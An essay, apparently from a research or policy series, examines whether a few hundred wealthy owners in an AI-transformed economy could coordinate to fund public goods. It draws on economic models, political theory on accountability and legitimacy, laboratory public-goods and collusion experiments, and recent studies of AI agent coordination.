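*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, and *y* is what they spend on projects that nobody else values, such as computer simulations of themselves. The last term, *g*, is everyone's total spending on a shared good that they all value slightly, such as new civilisations full of happy people. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

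In the first case, a single ruler owns everything. The ruler spends $400 on basics and the rest on private projects. After *x* dollars of spending on basics, another dollar of them is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 at $400. Beyond that point, a dollar of private projects is worth more than a dollar of basics, and it is always worth more than a dollar of the shared good.

If ten billion people have $10,000 each and don't coordinate, they reason in the same way. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects.

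If they can all commit to act together, each dollar that one person gives to the shared good brings ten billion dollars in total. This is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on private projects. Each person then spends $100 on basics and gives the other $9,900 to the shared good. Each person's *u* rises from 260 to 505, so everyone is better off by their own standards.

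Now suppose 3,000 owners hold everything and coordinate perfectly. Each has about $33 billion, and because they coordinate, each dollar that one of them commits brings $3,000 to the shared good. That $3,000 is worth 0.000000015 to the owner, less than a millionth of the value of a dollar spent on private projects, so the owners easily agree to give nothing.

| Who holds the $100 trillion | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
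|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 3,000 owners who coordinate | $1.2 million | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Olson's landowner bought the flood barrier because owning more land made it worth more to them. Here, greater wealth gives an owner more money to spend but doesn't make the shared good worth more to them. They still prefer spending a dollar on private projects to spending it on the shared good by the same enormous margin, and only adding participants can change that margin.

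Suppose each person values a dollar spent on the shared good *m* times as much as a dollar spent on their private projects. If *N* people each commit a dollar, each gives up $1 of value and gains *m* × *N* dollars, so the deal is worthwhile when *N* ≥ 1/*m*. In the example, *m* is 5 × 10⁻¹² divided by 0.025, or one five-billionth, so the deal takes five billion people. If *m* were 1/1,000, it would take a thousand. Three thousand owners would then get $3 of value for each dollar they gave up, and a million people would get $1,000.

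Forethought thinks values of 1/*m* in the thousands or millions are quite plausible, and values in the billions somewhat plausible. Three thousand owners would therefore fund some moral public goods but not many others.

Free-riding can still prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. Forethought modelled a contract in which people promise to give a dollar if at least 90 per cent of the group signs. With 1,000 people who each value the shared good at 1 per cent of private spending (an *m* of 1/100), the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 1/1,000, but almost always fails if *m* is 1/100,000, even though each person would gain $900 for a dollar. For any given *m*, larger groups do better in this model because they have more to gain, whereas the argument for concentration implies that smaller groups should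 do better.

Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve the problem, and prefers a government that taxes a broad population to pay for what people vote for. The economist Milton Friedman, whom Forethought credits with first describing moral public goods, thought in 1962 that public pressure could be enough in small communities. Such pressure might help a few hundred owners who knew each other, if there were enough of them to make the deal worthwhile.

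### When fewer people would give more

These results depend heavily on the assumption that people never tire of private projects. In Christiano's kingdom they do, because each extra dollar matters less to a noble than the last. If one noble had the income of all thousand, another dollar would matter so little that this noble would give voluntarily until the peasants had half of the kingdom's income. The thousand nobles would vote for a tax that gave the peasants the same share, so in this case concentrating the income has the same effect as the tax.

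Forethought found the same pattern when both private projects and the shared good have diminishing returns. Suppose *u* = √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is now all of an owner's private spending. One ruler gives about 1 per cent of the world's wealth to the shared good. Three thousand owners who don't coordinate give about 0.0003 per cent, because each has private wants to satisfy first. If they do coordinate, they give 97 per cent. With preferences like these, a few thousand owners are enough to fund the shared good well, but whether they do depends almost entirely on whether they can bind one another to an agreement.

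A single ruler can contribute more to the shared good than even a large group that coordinates. If everyone wants only a fixed amount for themselves, the ruler has just one person's wants to meet, and the rest can go to the shared good. The number of powerholders makes no difference if people always give a fixed share of their income, which is roughly how they treat charity today.

The number of owners would also matter less if they accepted an unusual theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It starts from the idea that this universe or others may contain vast numbers of beings who make decisions much as we do. If so, someone who funds a widely valued good gains evidence that those beings will do so too. A lone ruler who accepted this reasoning would behave like a member of an enormous group. But few powerful people are likely to base their spending on this theory.

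Finally, something that all the powerholders value may not appeal to anyone else. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to the world. That person would do better to join a billion fellow nationalists than all ten billion people. Similarly, 3,000 owners might coordinate on something that owners like and other people don't.

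### How many powerholders would be best

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that a nearly ideal future would be most likely if between 10,000 and a million people held power, assuming they differed from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

Part of the estimate comes from a story about who ends up with the resources of distant space. It has four types of character:

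- Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which Forethought assumes is the right goal.
- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or empty, untouched space.
- Easygoers want a pleasant life nearby and don't care much about distant galaxies.
- Destroyers would ruin everything, for example by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe.

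The easygoers leave distant space to the bodhisattvas and rivals, who divide it in proportion to their numbers. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a small group will probably contain neither, and the resources will go to waste. A large group will contain both, and the bodhisattvas will get about half. The table shows the results for several group sizes, first without destroyers and then with one per 100,000 people, assuming that a single destroyer makes the future worthless.

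| Powerholders | Average share of possible value, no destroyers | With one destroyer per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | less than 0.01% |

Adding people never hurts if there are no destroyers, but with destroyers the best number in this example is about 15,000. All of these rates are guesses. Forethought's range for bodhisattvas is one person in four to one in a million, and it calls its range for destroyers, one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, a "wild guess". It also doubts that one person could do so much damage, since the other powerholders would probably see the danger and prevent it.

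The estimate also depends on moral public goods, for which Forethought guesses that *m* lies somewhere between one in a million and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. It doubts that *m* is often smaller, because such a weak preference would be hard to distinguish from none. On this guess, 3,000 owners who could coordinate would meet the threshold about 58 per cent of the time, 300 owners about 41 per cent, and a million people always. The five-billion threshold in the earlier example came from a much lower *m*.

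Powerholders may also improve one another's judgement. A sole ruler might hear only flattery, but even ten or a hundred independent equals could correct that. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who will argue for a rare but important moral idea, though Forethought expects little benefit beyond about 10,000 people. Because the largest gains come from the first few thousand people, Forethought worries more about a tiny group seizing power than about rising inequality.

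By these figures, 3,000 owners would be far better than one and not hugely worse than 10,000. But real owners wouldn't be a random sample of humanity. If 3,000 investors in AI companies had only as much moral variety as 300 randomly chosen people, their average share of possible value in the table would fall from 23 per cent to 3 per cent. The benefits would also shrink if more than one powerholder in ten were a rival, because a few bodhisattvas would then get little of distant space and most of the value would have to come from deals over shared goods.

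Forethought thinks the best number of people to hold power is probably higher than its models imply, because they leave out several objections to concentrated power. Extreme concentration is unfair, and people often achieve it by illegitimate means such as coups. Many ways of gaining that much power also favour the wrong sort of person.

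## Accountability and legitimacy

An elected assembly has the advantages of small numbers without concentrated ownership. The US House of Representatives has 435 voting members and the British House of Commons has 650, which is about the number of owners in the argument for concentration. These members already make collective decisions for whole countries. Anyone with an urgent case can visit them one by one, and they can overrule dissenters by majority vote.

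In *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their constitution, James Madison wrote that a representative assembly needs enough members to guard against "the cabals of a few" and few enough to avoid "the confusion of a multitude". *The Federalist 55* (1788) argued that sixty or seventy people are safer to trust with power than six or seven, who can too easily combine for improper purposes. By the same account, six or seven hundred aren't necessarily ten times safer than sixty or seventy, and six or seven thousand are worse, because passion defeats reason in a crowd. Even if every citizen had been a Socrates, "every Athenian assembly would still have been a mob". In *The Federalist 58* (1788), Madison argued that a few skilful speakers end up directing any very large assembly.

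Madison would have agreed that a few hundred people can deliberate better than a multitude. But he thought that the smaller a ruling group is, the more easily its members "concert and execute their plans of oppression", and he wanted that kind of coordination to be difficult. He also warned against letting people judge their own cause. When a legislature votes on a law about private debts, creditors and debtors are both judging their own cause, and the larger side tends to win. If a few hundred owners voted on a property tax, people without property would have no vote at all.

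Publius was willing to trust the first House, which would have just 65 members, because voters would elect its members every two years and the state legislatures would watch them. The important question is therefore whether others can remove the few people who hold power.

Madison did see one advantage in permanence. He wrote that the fewer and more permanent the people in power are, the more each of them cares about whatever affects the government. He therefore predicted that the small Senate would give way to the larger House in a standoff over money, because the senators would be more afraid of a collapse. His reasoning is close to Olson's idea of an encompassing interest.

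### What the power to remove does

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) distinguishes two ways the power to remove somebody can help. It lets the public select better people, and it gives bad people a reason to behave well.

A model in Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2010) includes both effects. Suppose that a corrupt mayor gets one chance to steal each term, worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Being mayor is worth another 30 in prestige, and the mayor values next term's gains at 90 per cent of this term's. A second term is then worth 0.9 × (50 + 30) = 72. If voters throw out any mayor they catch stealing, the corrupt mayor will pass up every opportunity worth less than 72, which is 72 per cent of them. In the final term, with no election to lose, the mayor will steal whatever is on offer.

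The threat of removal also makes corrupt mayors harder to identify, because it leads some of them to behave honestly in their first term. If half of all candidates are honest and 72 per cent of corrupt mayors have a clean first term, a mayor with a clean first term has only about a 58 per cent chance of being honest (0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72)).

Ferraz and Finan tested the model in Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row and federal auditors inspect the accounts of many towns. First-term mayors misappropriated 27 per cent less than second-term mayors, a difference of about $55,000 in a typical town. The result held when Ferraz and Finan compared towns where a sitting mayor had barely won re-election with towns where one had barely lost. Every town had one mayor, so this evidence separates the effect of accountability from the effect of how many people hold power.

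The two groups of mayors behaved much the same in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. Elections may therefore matter less where others can expose and punish wrongdoing. In principle, courts and newspapers could restrain owners too, if the owners didn't control them.

Removal doesn't always work well. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models a system in which some politicians always work hard and others would rather shirk. When voters can judge performance accurately and politicians care about the future, the threat of removal can make even the shirkers work. But under the same conditions, voters can also end up repeatedly replacing politicians while some of the replacements continue to shirk. When the threat is too weak to keep shirkers working, voters eventually identify them and replace them until they find a good politician to keep. A society that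 can't remove its rulers can neither use this threat nor replace bad rulers, so it depends on its first rulers and their heirs being good.

Owners today can lose their position if they run a company badly, because customers can leave and the company can fail. But customers have influence in proportion to what they spend, and people who buy nothing from a company can't punish it this way.

### How many supporters a leader needs

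Even a dictator needs some people's support. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) bases a theory of government on this fact, and their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, develops the theory. (This is not the Bueno de Mesquita who helped to model the AGI race.) In the theory, the winning coalition is the people whose support keeps a leader in power, and the selectorate is everyone with a chance of joining that coalition. When King Richard I of England died in 1199, a selectorate of 197 barons and the pope, mostly great landowners, chose John as the next king.

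A leader can reward supporters with private favours, such as contracts and protection from the law, or with public goods. Suppose a leader in a country of 100,000 people has a budget of 100, which could buy public goods worth 0.02 to every resident, or 2,000 in total. If the leader has 10 supporters, the same money could give each of them favours worth 10, which they would much prefer to the public goods. If the leader has 10,000 supporters, each would get only 0.01 in favours, so they would prefer the public goods.

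Leaders can also split the budget between private payments to supporters and public goods. If spending *p* on public goods is worth 0.002√*p* to each resident, a leader with *W* supporters pleases them most by maximizing (100 − *p*)/*W* + 0.002√*p*. The best choice is *p* = (*W*/1,000)², up to the full budget.

| Supporters the leader needs | Spent on public goods | Spent on favours | Favours for each supporter |
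|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99 | 0.099 |
| 3,000 | 9 | 91 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a government that had to please only 3,000 owners would spend 9 per cent of its budget on public goods, even though the country as a whole would gain most if the government spent its entire budget on them.

A small coalition drawn from a large population is also very loyal. Any of the 10 supporters who helps a rival to power has perhaps one chance in 10,000 of being among the rival's ten, and stands to lose favours worth 10. A handful of insiders could organise a coup more easily than 10,000 people, but they have little reason to try just because the leader governs badly.

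Companies often work the same way. According to Farnam Street's summary of a later book, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put most publicly traded companies on the dictatorial side of the scale, because a chief executive can usually keep the job by pleasing very few people.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the theory with Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and, from 1885 to 1908, personally owned the Congo Free State. In Belgium he depended on an elected government, and supported public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo he depended on a private army with 400 European officers. His overseers forced people to gather ivory and rubber, and beat, maimed or killed those who missed their quotas. The regime may have killed as many as 10 million people. The comparison holds the ruler's character constant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of whose support he needed,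 because racism and distance also help to explain why he treated the two populations so differently.

The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the 2003 book had credited coalition size with effects that might come from other features of democracy. When they corrected the method, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or changed direction. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism but ran new tests, in which coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, later found generally favourable results using a better measure. But *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that both concepts are hard to apply in dictatorships,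 where formal rules for choosing a leader may not matter. The dispute is mostly about whether large coalitions or other parts of democracy produce the benefits, and unaccountable owners would provide neither.

### The right to decide

Suppose that the owners turned out to be generous and governed well. Some philosophers think that their rule would still be wrong.

The Romans used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on a master, as Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination*. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit discussed the Roman example of a slave with a kind master. The slave is still subject to the master, because he can do as he pleases only while the master lets him, and the master may change his mind. Pettit defends a tradition in which liberty means independence from arbitrary power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Only a check that the master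 doesn't control, such as a law that a court will enforce against the master, can give the slave that independence.

On this view, coordination among owners can be a threat. An employee who can leave for a rival company is less dependent on any one employer, but loses that protection if all the employers act together. Other people also find it harder to play owners off against each other as the owners get better at agreeing.

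Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so people under a reliably kind master may have a great deal of freedom. Even if these critics are right, we would need good evidence about how several hundred people and their heirs would behave for generations.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) addresses a different defence of rule by the few, that they know best. Estlund accepts that some people understand politics better than others, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor who knows which medicine you should take has no right to force you to take it. His reply to a would-be expert ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that authority over people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts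 are. Any group picked for its knowledge may also share biases that nobody has noticed. He doesn't think fairness alone can justify democracy, because tossing a coin would also be fair. He defends democracy partly because he expects it to make better decisions than chance.

Under another principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Medieval lawyers took a version of this from Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all." The principle clearly counts against letting a few owners decide how much risk humanity should take with AI. But it also poses a problem for national legislatures. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and the rest have no vote for the Congress that regulates most of the leading AI companies.

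People with more at stake may deserve more say in decisions about money, as an owner might argue. But in a catastrophe that kills everyone, a billionaire has no more at stake than anybody else, because each person loses one life.

### Results, knowledge and emergencies

Many people accept unelected institutions because those institutions do their job. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this output legitimacy. In Joseph Raz's philosophical version, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. If rule by owners were the only way to prevent a war that would kill billions, it would be hard to insist on a vote first.

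Defending concentrated power by its results requires evidence of good results, and nobody has any for rule by several hundred owners. In Gan's model of the AI race, the big reduction in risk came from a rule that bound every lab, which a legislature could also impose. Legitimacy based on results should also end when the results turn bad. Central banks set interest rates without asking voters, but legislatures gave them that job and can take it away.

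There are also good reasons to keep some decisions away from elections. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, show that the need to win re-election can lead officials to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities, so it may be better to leave some questions to officials who don't face voters. *Blame the Principals* goes further and argues that voters are irrational about both policy and how they discipline politicians. Parliaments do have these weaknesses, and an assembly that fears its voters may well put off a costly measure against a distant danger. But a judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside when that company comes to court, and owners deciding how to regulate their own companies would have the same conflict of interest.

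Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is the most direct challenge to equal voting. Brennan compares the electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without looking at the evidence. He argues that citizens have a right to competent government, just as the defendant has a right to a competent jury. He therefore considers several forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One would limit the vote to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, another would give such people extra votes, and a third would choose voters by lottery and require them to study the issues.

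None of these proposals would put the rich in charge. If only one American adult in ten passed the test, there would still be more than 25 million voters. People can become very rich through inheritance, luck or a talent for business, none of which is evidence that they understand epidemics or what poor people need. The heads of AI companies are a harder case, because some of them know a great deal about the technology. That is a good reason to ask for their advice, but it applies equally to their employees and to academics who own no shares. Brennan also requires decision-makers to act in good faith, which is difficult to guarantee when they stand to gain billions.

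In an emergency there may be no time to consult the whole public. For such cases, the Roman Republic let a consul name a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, for no more than six months. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held the office without that limit, and the Republic didn't survive long after them. The early dictators are a good precedent for letting very few people act quickly, but others appointed them and their power expired on a fixed date. Concentrated wealth lacks both limits, since nobody appoints its owners and they keep their property after the crisis ends.

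### Power without equals

The defences based on results and on knowledge both depend on good people staying good once they have power. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) explains why they might not, comparing a single dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts whoever uses it.

Most people want to do good but also want other things, and the people around them reward decency and punish its absence. Faking good motives all the time is hard, so many people find it easier to acquire them. Those rewards and punishments no longer matter much to someone with enough power, and subordinates hold back bad news. People willing to act unethically to gain power are also more likely to get it, and may then persuade themselves that they did the right thing. Cotton-Barratt expects the same to happen to organisations.

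The account is plausible but remains a hypothesis, and experiments on how power changes behaviour can test only parts of it. Some people draw the opposite conclusion about absolute power, arguing that a ruler with nothing to fear, and with AI advisers who always told the truth, would have little reason to be cruel and plenty of time to become wiser. Cotton-Barratt concedes that such a ruler would at least no longer need to do wrong to gain power. But several hundred rival owners would not be that secure, and a comfortable ruler might never ask the advisers an unwelcome question.

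Having several powerholders should help with accountability. Like Forethought, Cotton-Barratt finds several competing AI projects less worrying than one. The projects could punish one another's misconduct, and outsiders with access to their AI would have more bargaining power with them, though much of this benefit would be lost if the projects colluded.

Five hundred owners would have plenty of equals, so they might avoid the worst kind of insulation. But equals mostly enforce the rules that matter to them. In Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, the aristocrat Vronsky lives by a code that obliges him to pay a card-sharp but not his tailor. The owners might likewise hold one another strictly to a treaty but feel no pressure over how they treat everyone else.

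## Laboratory experiments on group size, inequality and delegation

Olson expected small groups to act where large ones would not. Experimenters have tested this by paying volunteers to play games in which each person gains by free-riding. Most volunteers are students, and they rarely have more than about €40 at stake.

### The public goods game

In the standard version, four players each receive 50 tokens. A token is worth one cent to a player who keeps it. A token put into a group account pays 0.3 cents to every player, including the giver. The group gets 1.2 cents in total, but the giver loses 0.7 cents.

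Each player earns 60 cents if everyone gives everything and 50 cents if everyone keeps everything. If one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player earns 95 cents and the others earn 45 each. Keeping every token pays best whatever the others do, so purely selfish players would finish with 50 cents each.

Real players do a little better than that. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) note in *Public good provision by large groups* that players in small groups typically start by giving 30 to 50 per cent of their money and then give less each round.

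### Whether larger groups give less

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 of these games, played by 1,908 American students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Most of the students made one decision every few days and earned extra course credit instead of cash. When each token paid 0.3 cents to every player, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When it paid 0.75 cents, group size made no discernible difference.

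This comparison favors the large groups. A token that pays 0.3 cents to everyone is worth a total of 1.2 cents to a group of four and 30 cents to a group of a hundred. If everyone gives all their tokens, each member of the small group gains 10 cents a round and each member of the large one gains $14.50. Isaac and colleagues also tried groups of 40 in which a token paid only 0.03 cents to each player, again 1.2 cents in total. Those groups gave about as little as the groups of four had.

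Weimann and colleagues tested Olson's claim more directly, with 5,160 students. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play at once. In each round, every player had €1.20 to keep or give. In some groups of 100, players got back only two cents of each euro they gave. They still gave 13 per cent of their money on average, although Olson's theory implies that hardly anyone would give. In groups of 100 where players got back four cents, they gave 23 per cent, which was not significantly less than the 27 per cent given in groups of eight where players got back 25 cents.

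Regrouping these results by how much a euro was worth to the whole group separates the effect of group size from the effect of a more valuable good.

| What the whole group got from each euro given | Average share given, smaller group | Average share given, larger group |
|---|---|---|
| €1.20 | 12% (20 people) | 11% (60 people) |
| €2.00 | 27% (8 people) | 13% (100 people) |
| €2.40 | 19% (40 people) | 20% (60 people) |
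| €3.60 | 26% (30 people) | 26% (60 people) |

Group size hardly mattered between 20 and 60 people, but groups of eight gave twice as much as groups of 100. This gives some support to the argument for concentration when applied to the eight American companies behind frontier AI, but much less when applied to a class of several hundred owners. For a good like the flood barrier, the large group's disadvantage shrinks or disappears.

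These games probably understate what a small group can do. Weimann and colleagues point out that the players were anonymous, whereas members of a real small group usually talk face to face and care about their reputations. No one tested a group of 3,000, let alone one the size of an electorate.

Averages also don't show how widely contributions varied. In Isaac and colleagues' groups of 100, nearly two in five players gave nothing in the last round, while 15 to 20 per cent still gave everything. That many holdouts would wreck an agreement that needs everyone to take part, though a fund that only needs a lot of money could survive them.

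Giving declines in small groups too. Isaac and colleagues had groups of ten experienced players play 40 rounds, and their giving fell from 57.5 to 6.8 per cent. In a 60-round game, it fell from 51 to 19 per cent. Giving declined more slowly when more rounds remained, so owners who expected to deal with one another for decades might keep giving for longer than students who knew when the experiment would end.

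### Rich and poor players facing the same disaster

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues put 240 German students into anonymous groups of six. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 50 per cent chance of losing all they had left.

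The computer decided everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took a total of €6 from each player. In the others, it took a total of €12 from each of three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, so the rich players started the fourth round with €40 each and the poor players with €28. In some groups, players could also announce twice during the game how much they planned to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

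| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success harder, but with ten groups of each kind, the difference between five successes and two could easily be chance. The announcements probably helped, especially in the unequal groups, and players largely kept their promises. In the last three rounds, the unequal groups promised €32.60 on average and paid €31.80.

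Success in the unequal groups depended a great deal on how much the rich players paid early on. In the first round they controlled, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. The poor players would not make up for rich players who held back. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players said the rich should have paid more, but only 62 per cent of the rich players agreed.

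The three rich players could only just have reached the target without help, by paying the maximum in all seven remaining rounds. Each would then have kept €12, whereas paying nothing and taking the gamble gave each an expected €20. No player was therefore like Olson's landowner, who gains by paying for everything, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a few people own so much that they don't need the rest. It also favours the argument for concentration in one respect, because rich and poor players faced the same risk of losing everything they had left, while real owners may be able to buy protection from a disaster.

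*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* suggests why talking helps in a similar game. Players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages made no difference to genuine free-riders, but they helped willing players keep paying after the fund had fallen behind. Visiting 500 owners one by one might likewise encourage the willing ones without persuading the others.

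### When inequality helps

Players can also differ in productivity, meaning how much their contributions add to the shared good. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied this in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), using a mathematical model and an online game for pairs of players. Total welfare was highest when the more productive player also had more money. Cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive player had more. Extreme inequality prevented cooperation, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

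A simple example shows how both results can arise. Two players have $100 between them. One player's contributions are multiplied by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3, and the two split the total equally. Each gets back less than a dollar for every dollar they contribute, so each is tempted to free-ride. But if they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to stop contributing if the other stops.

| Productive player has | Other player has | Each receives if both give everything | Who would do better if neither gave |
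|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $80 | nobody |
| $80 | $20 | $89 | nobody |
| $20 | $80 | $71 | the player with $80 |
| $98 | $2 | $94.40 | the player with $98 |

In the last two rows, full cooperation leaves the richer player worse off than no cooperation, so the poorer player's threat to stop cooperating gives the richer player no reason to cooperate. In the second row, inequality raises the total from $160 to $178, and both players still want to take part.

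The second row could support the argument for concentration if wealth went to the people whose contributions did the most good. The heads of AI companies may fit this description for AI safety, since they control the systems that need to be made safe, but someone who inherited a property fortune probably doesn't. The last row suggests, though, that even very productive owners may lose interest in cooperating with people who have almost nothing to offer them. An experiment with pairs of players is also weak evidence about whether hundreds of owners could cooperate with one another.

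### Firms that succeed at their customers' expense

The clearest evidence that very small groups coordinate more easily comes from experiments on collusion. Each player runs a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms together earn the most if they all limit output, but each is tempted to sell more while the others keep the price up.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier market experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion between two firms. Three firms tended to produce about as much as theory predicts when each firm maximizes its own profit. Groups of four or five firms never colluded, and some competed so hard that the price fell close to what it would be with a great many sellers.

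Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms that act separately produce 66.7 in total and sell at a price of 33.3. If they collude, they produce 50 in total and sell at a price of 50.

Colluding would raise each firm's profit by 56 per cent if there are four firms, but by only 12.5 per cent if there are two. However, a firm that cheats while the others keep to the agreement gains a further 56 per cent with four firms and only 12.5 per cent with two. A larger group can therefore have a stronger reason to collude and still find the agreement harder to keep.

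More practice doesn't seem to remove the difference between pairs and groups of four. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, pairs of firms gradually began to collude, but no group of four colluded permanently.

Communication might help firms collude. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several experiments in which collusion became more common as the number of firms fell. In two of them, the comparison uses versions in which the players couldn't communicate. *Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment* summarises a large body of evidence from other games that people cooperate more when they can talk. The heads of AI companies can talk, although competition law limits what they may agree to. Experiments with four firms that can't communicate may therefore understate how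 well four real companies could coordinate.

When participants in these experiments coordinate successfully, they harm people outside the agreement. In the two-firm example, collusion raises the firms' combined profit by 278 and costs their customers 972. The experiments give no reason to expect that companies able to agree would choose a safety pause over higher prices.

### Sending someone else to negotiate

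Negotiators often decide for other people as well as themselves. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) gave 630 German students a game much like Tavoni and colleagues' climate game. Each group had to collect half of its money over ten rounds or face a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest. Fifteen groups of six and fifteen groups of 18 played for themselves. Another fifteen groups of 18 each consisted of six "countries" of three, and one member of each country, its representative, decided what all three would pay. Every group played three games, and the countries could replace their representatives after the first and second.

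In the first game, 60 per cent of the groups of six reached the target, compared with 33 per cent of the groups of 18. This fits the argument that concentration makes coordination easier, but with only fifteen groups of each size, the gap could be due to chance, and the later games showed no significant difference.

Only 33 per cent of the groups with representatives succeeded in the first game. The computer had picked these representatives at random, so the only difference from the groups of six was that they were spending other people's money while those people watched. They contributed significantly less than the players in the groups of six. The representatives whose countries re-elected them had paid less, on average, than those who were voted out. Of the 42 re-elected representatives who had paid less than their fair share, 34 did so again in the next game.

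Milinski and colleagues call this behaviour extortion. When a player steadily pays too little, the others must either make up the difference or probably lose everything, and over time they chose to pay. Across all three kinds of group, success rose from 40 per cent in the first game to 67 per cent in the third because the fair players took on more of the cost, while the selfish ones barely changed what they gave and went home with more money.

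These representatives were more like diplomats than legislators, because each answered to one country and no majority could order a country to pay. The same objection may therefore not apply to an elected assembly.

Concentrated ownership wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem either. A chief executive who bargains with rival companies is spending the money of shareholders who monitor the decisions, and they may prefer an executive who leaves the costly precautions to others. Only owners who answer to nobody would avoid that pressure, and nobody could hold them accountable for anything else.

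### One AI agent or many

People have begun to delegate long tasks to AI agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent acting for a whole group with a team of agents that each acted for one person. They used five AI models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, where between 4 and 52 agents had to share something scarce. The table gives the results for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in three of the settings.

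| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a budget for AI use | share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

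In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Separate agents failed for several reasons, and not always because they were selfish. When the teams sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Among the personal assistants, one nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often placed it before the message arrived.

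Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same information and no conflict of interest. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents had to divide themselves between two services without seeing one another's choices. With no one to assign them, they sometimes all drew the same conclusion from the same evidence and picked the same service. They then completed fewer jobs than they would have by choosing at random with the right odds.

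The single agent in *Worse Together* had no jobs of its own, had no reason to favour one user over another, and received every user's request directly. A powerful owner who ran the shared budget would have jobs in the queue and might never hear from the people at the back of it, so these results may not support central control by such an owner.

The remedies are better evidence on this point because they left each user with a separate agent. In the budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own. Every version of the leader improved the team's results, including versions that could only give advice. Leaders that ranked jobs by value beat the single agent in groups of four and eight. In the clinic setting, giving every agent clearer instructions raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

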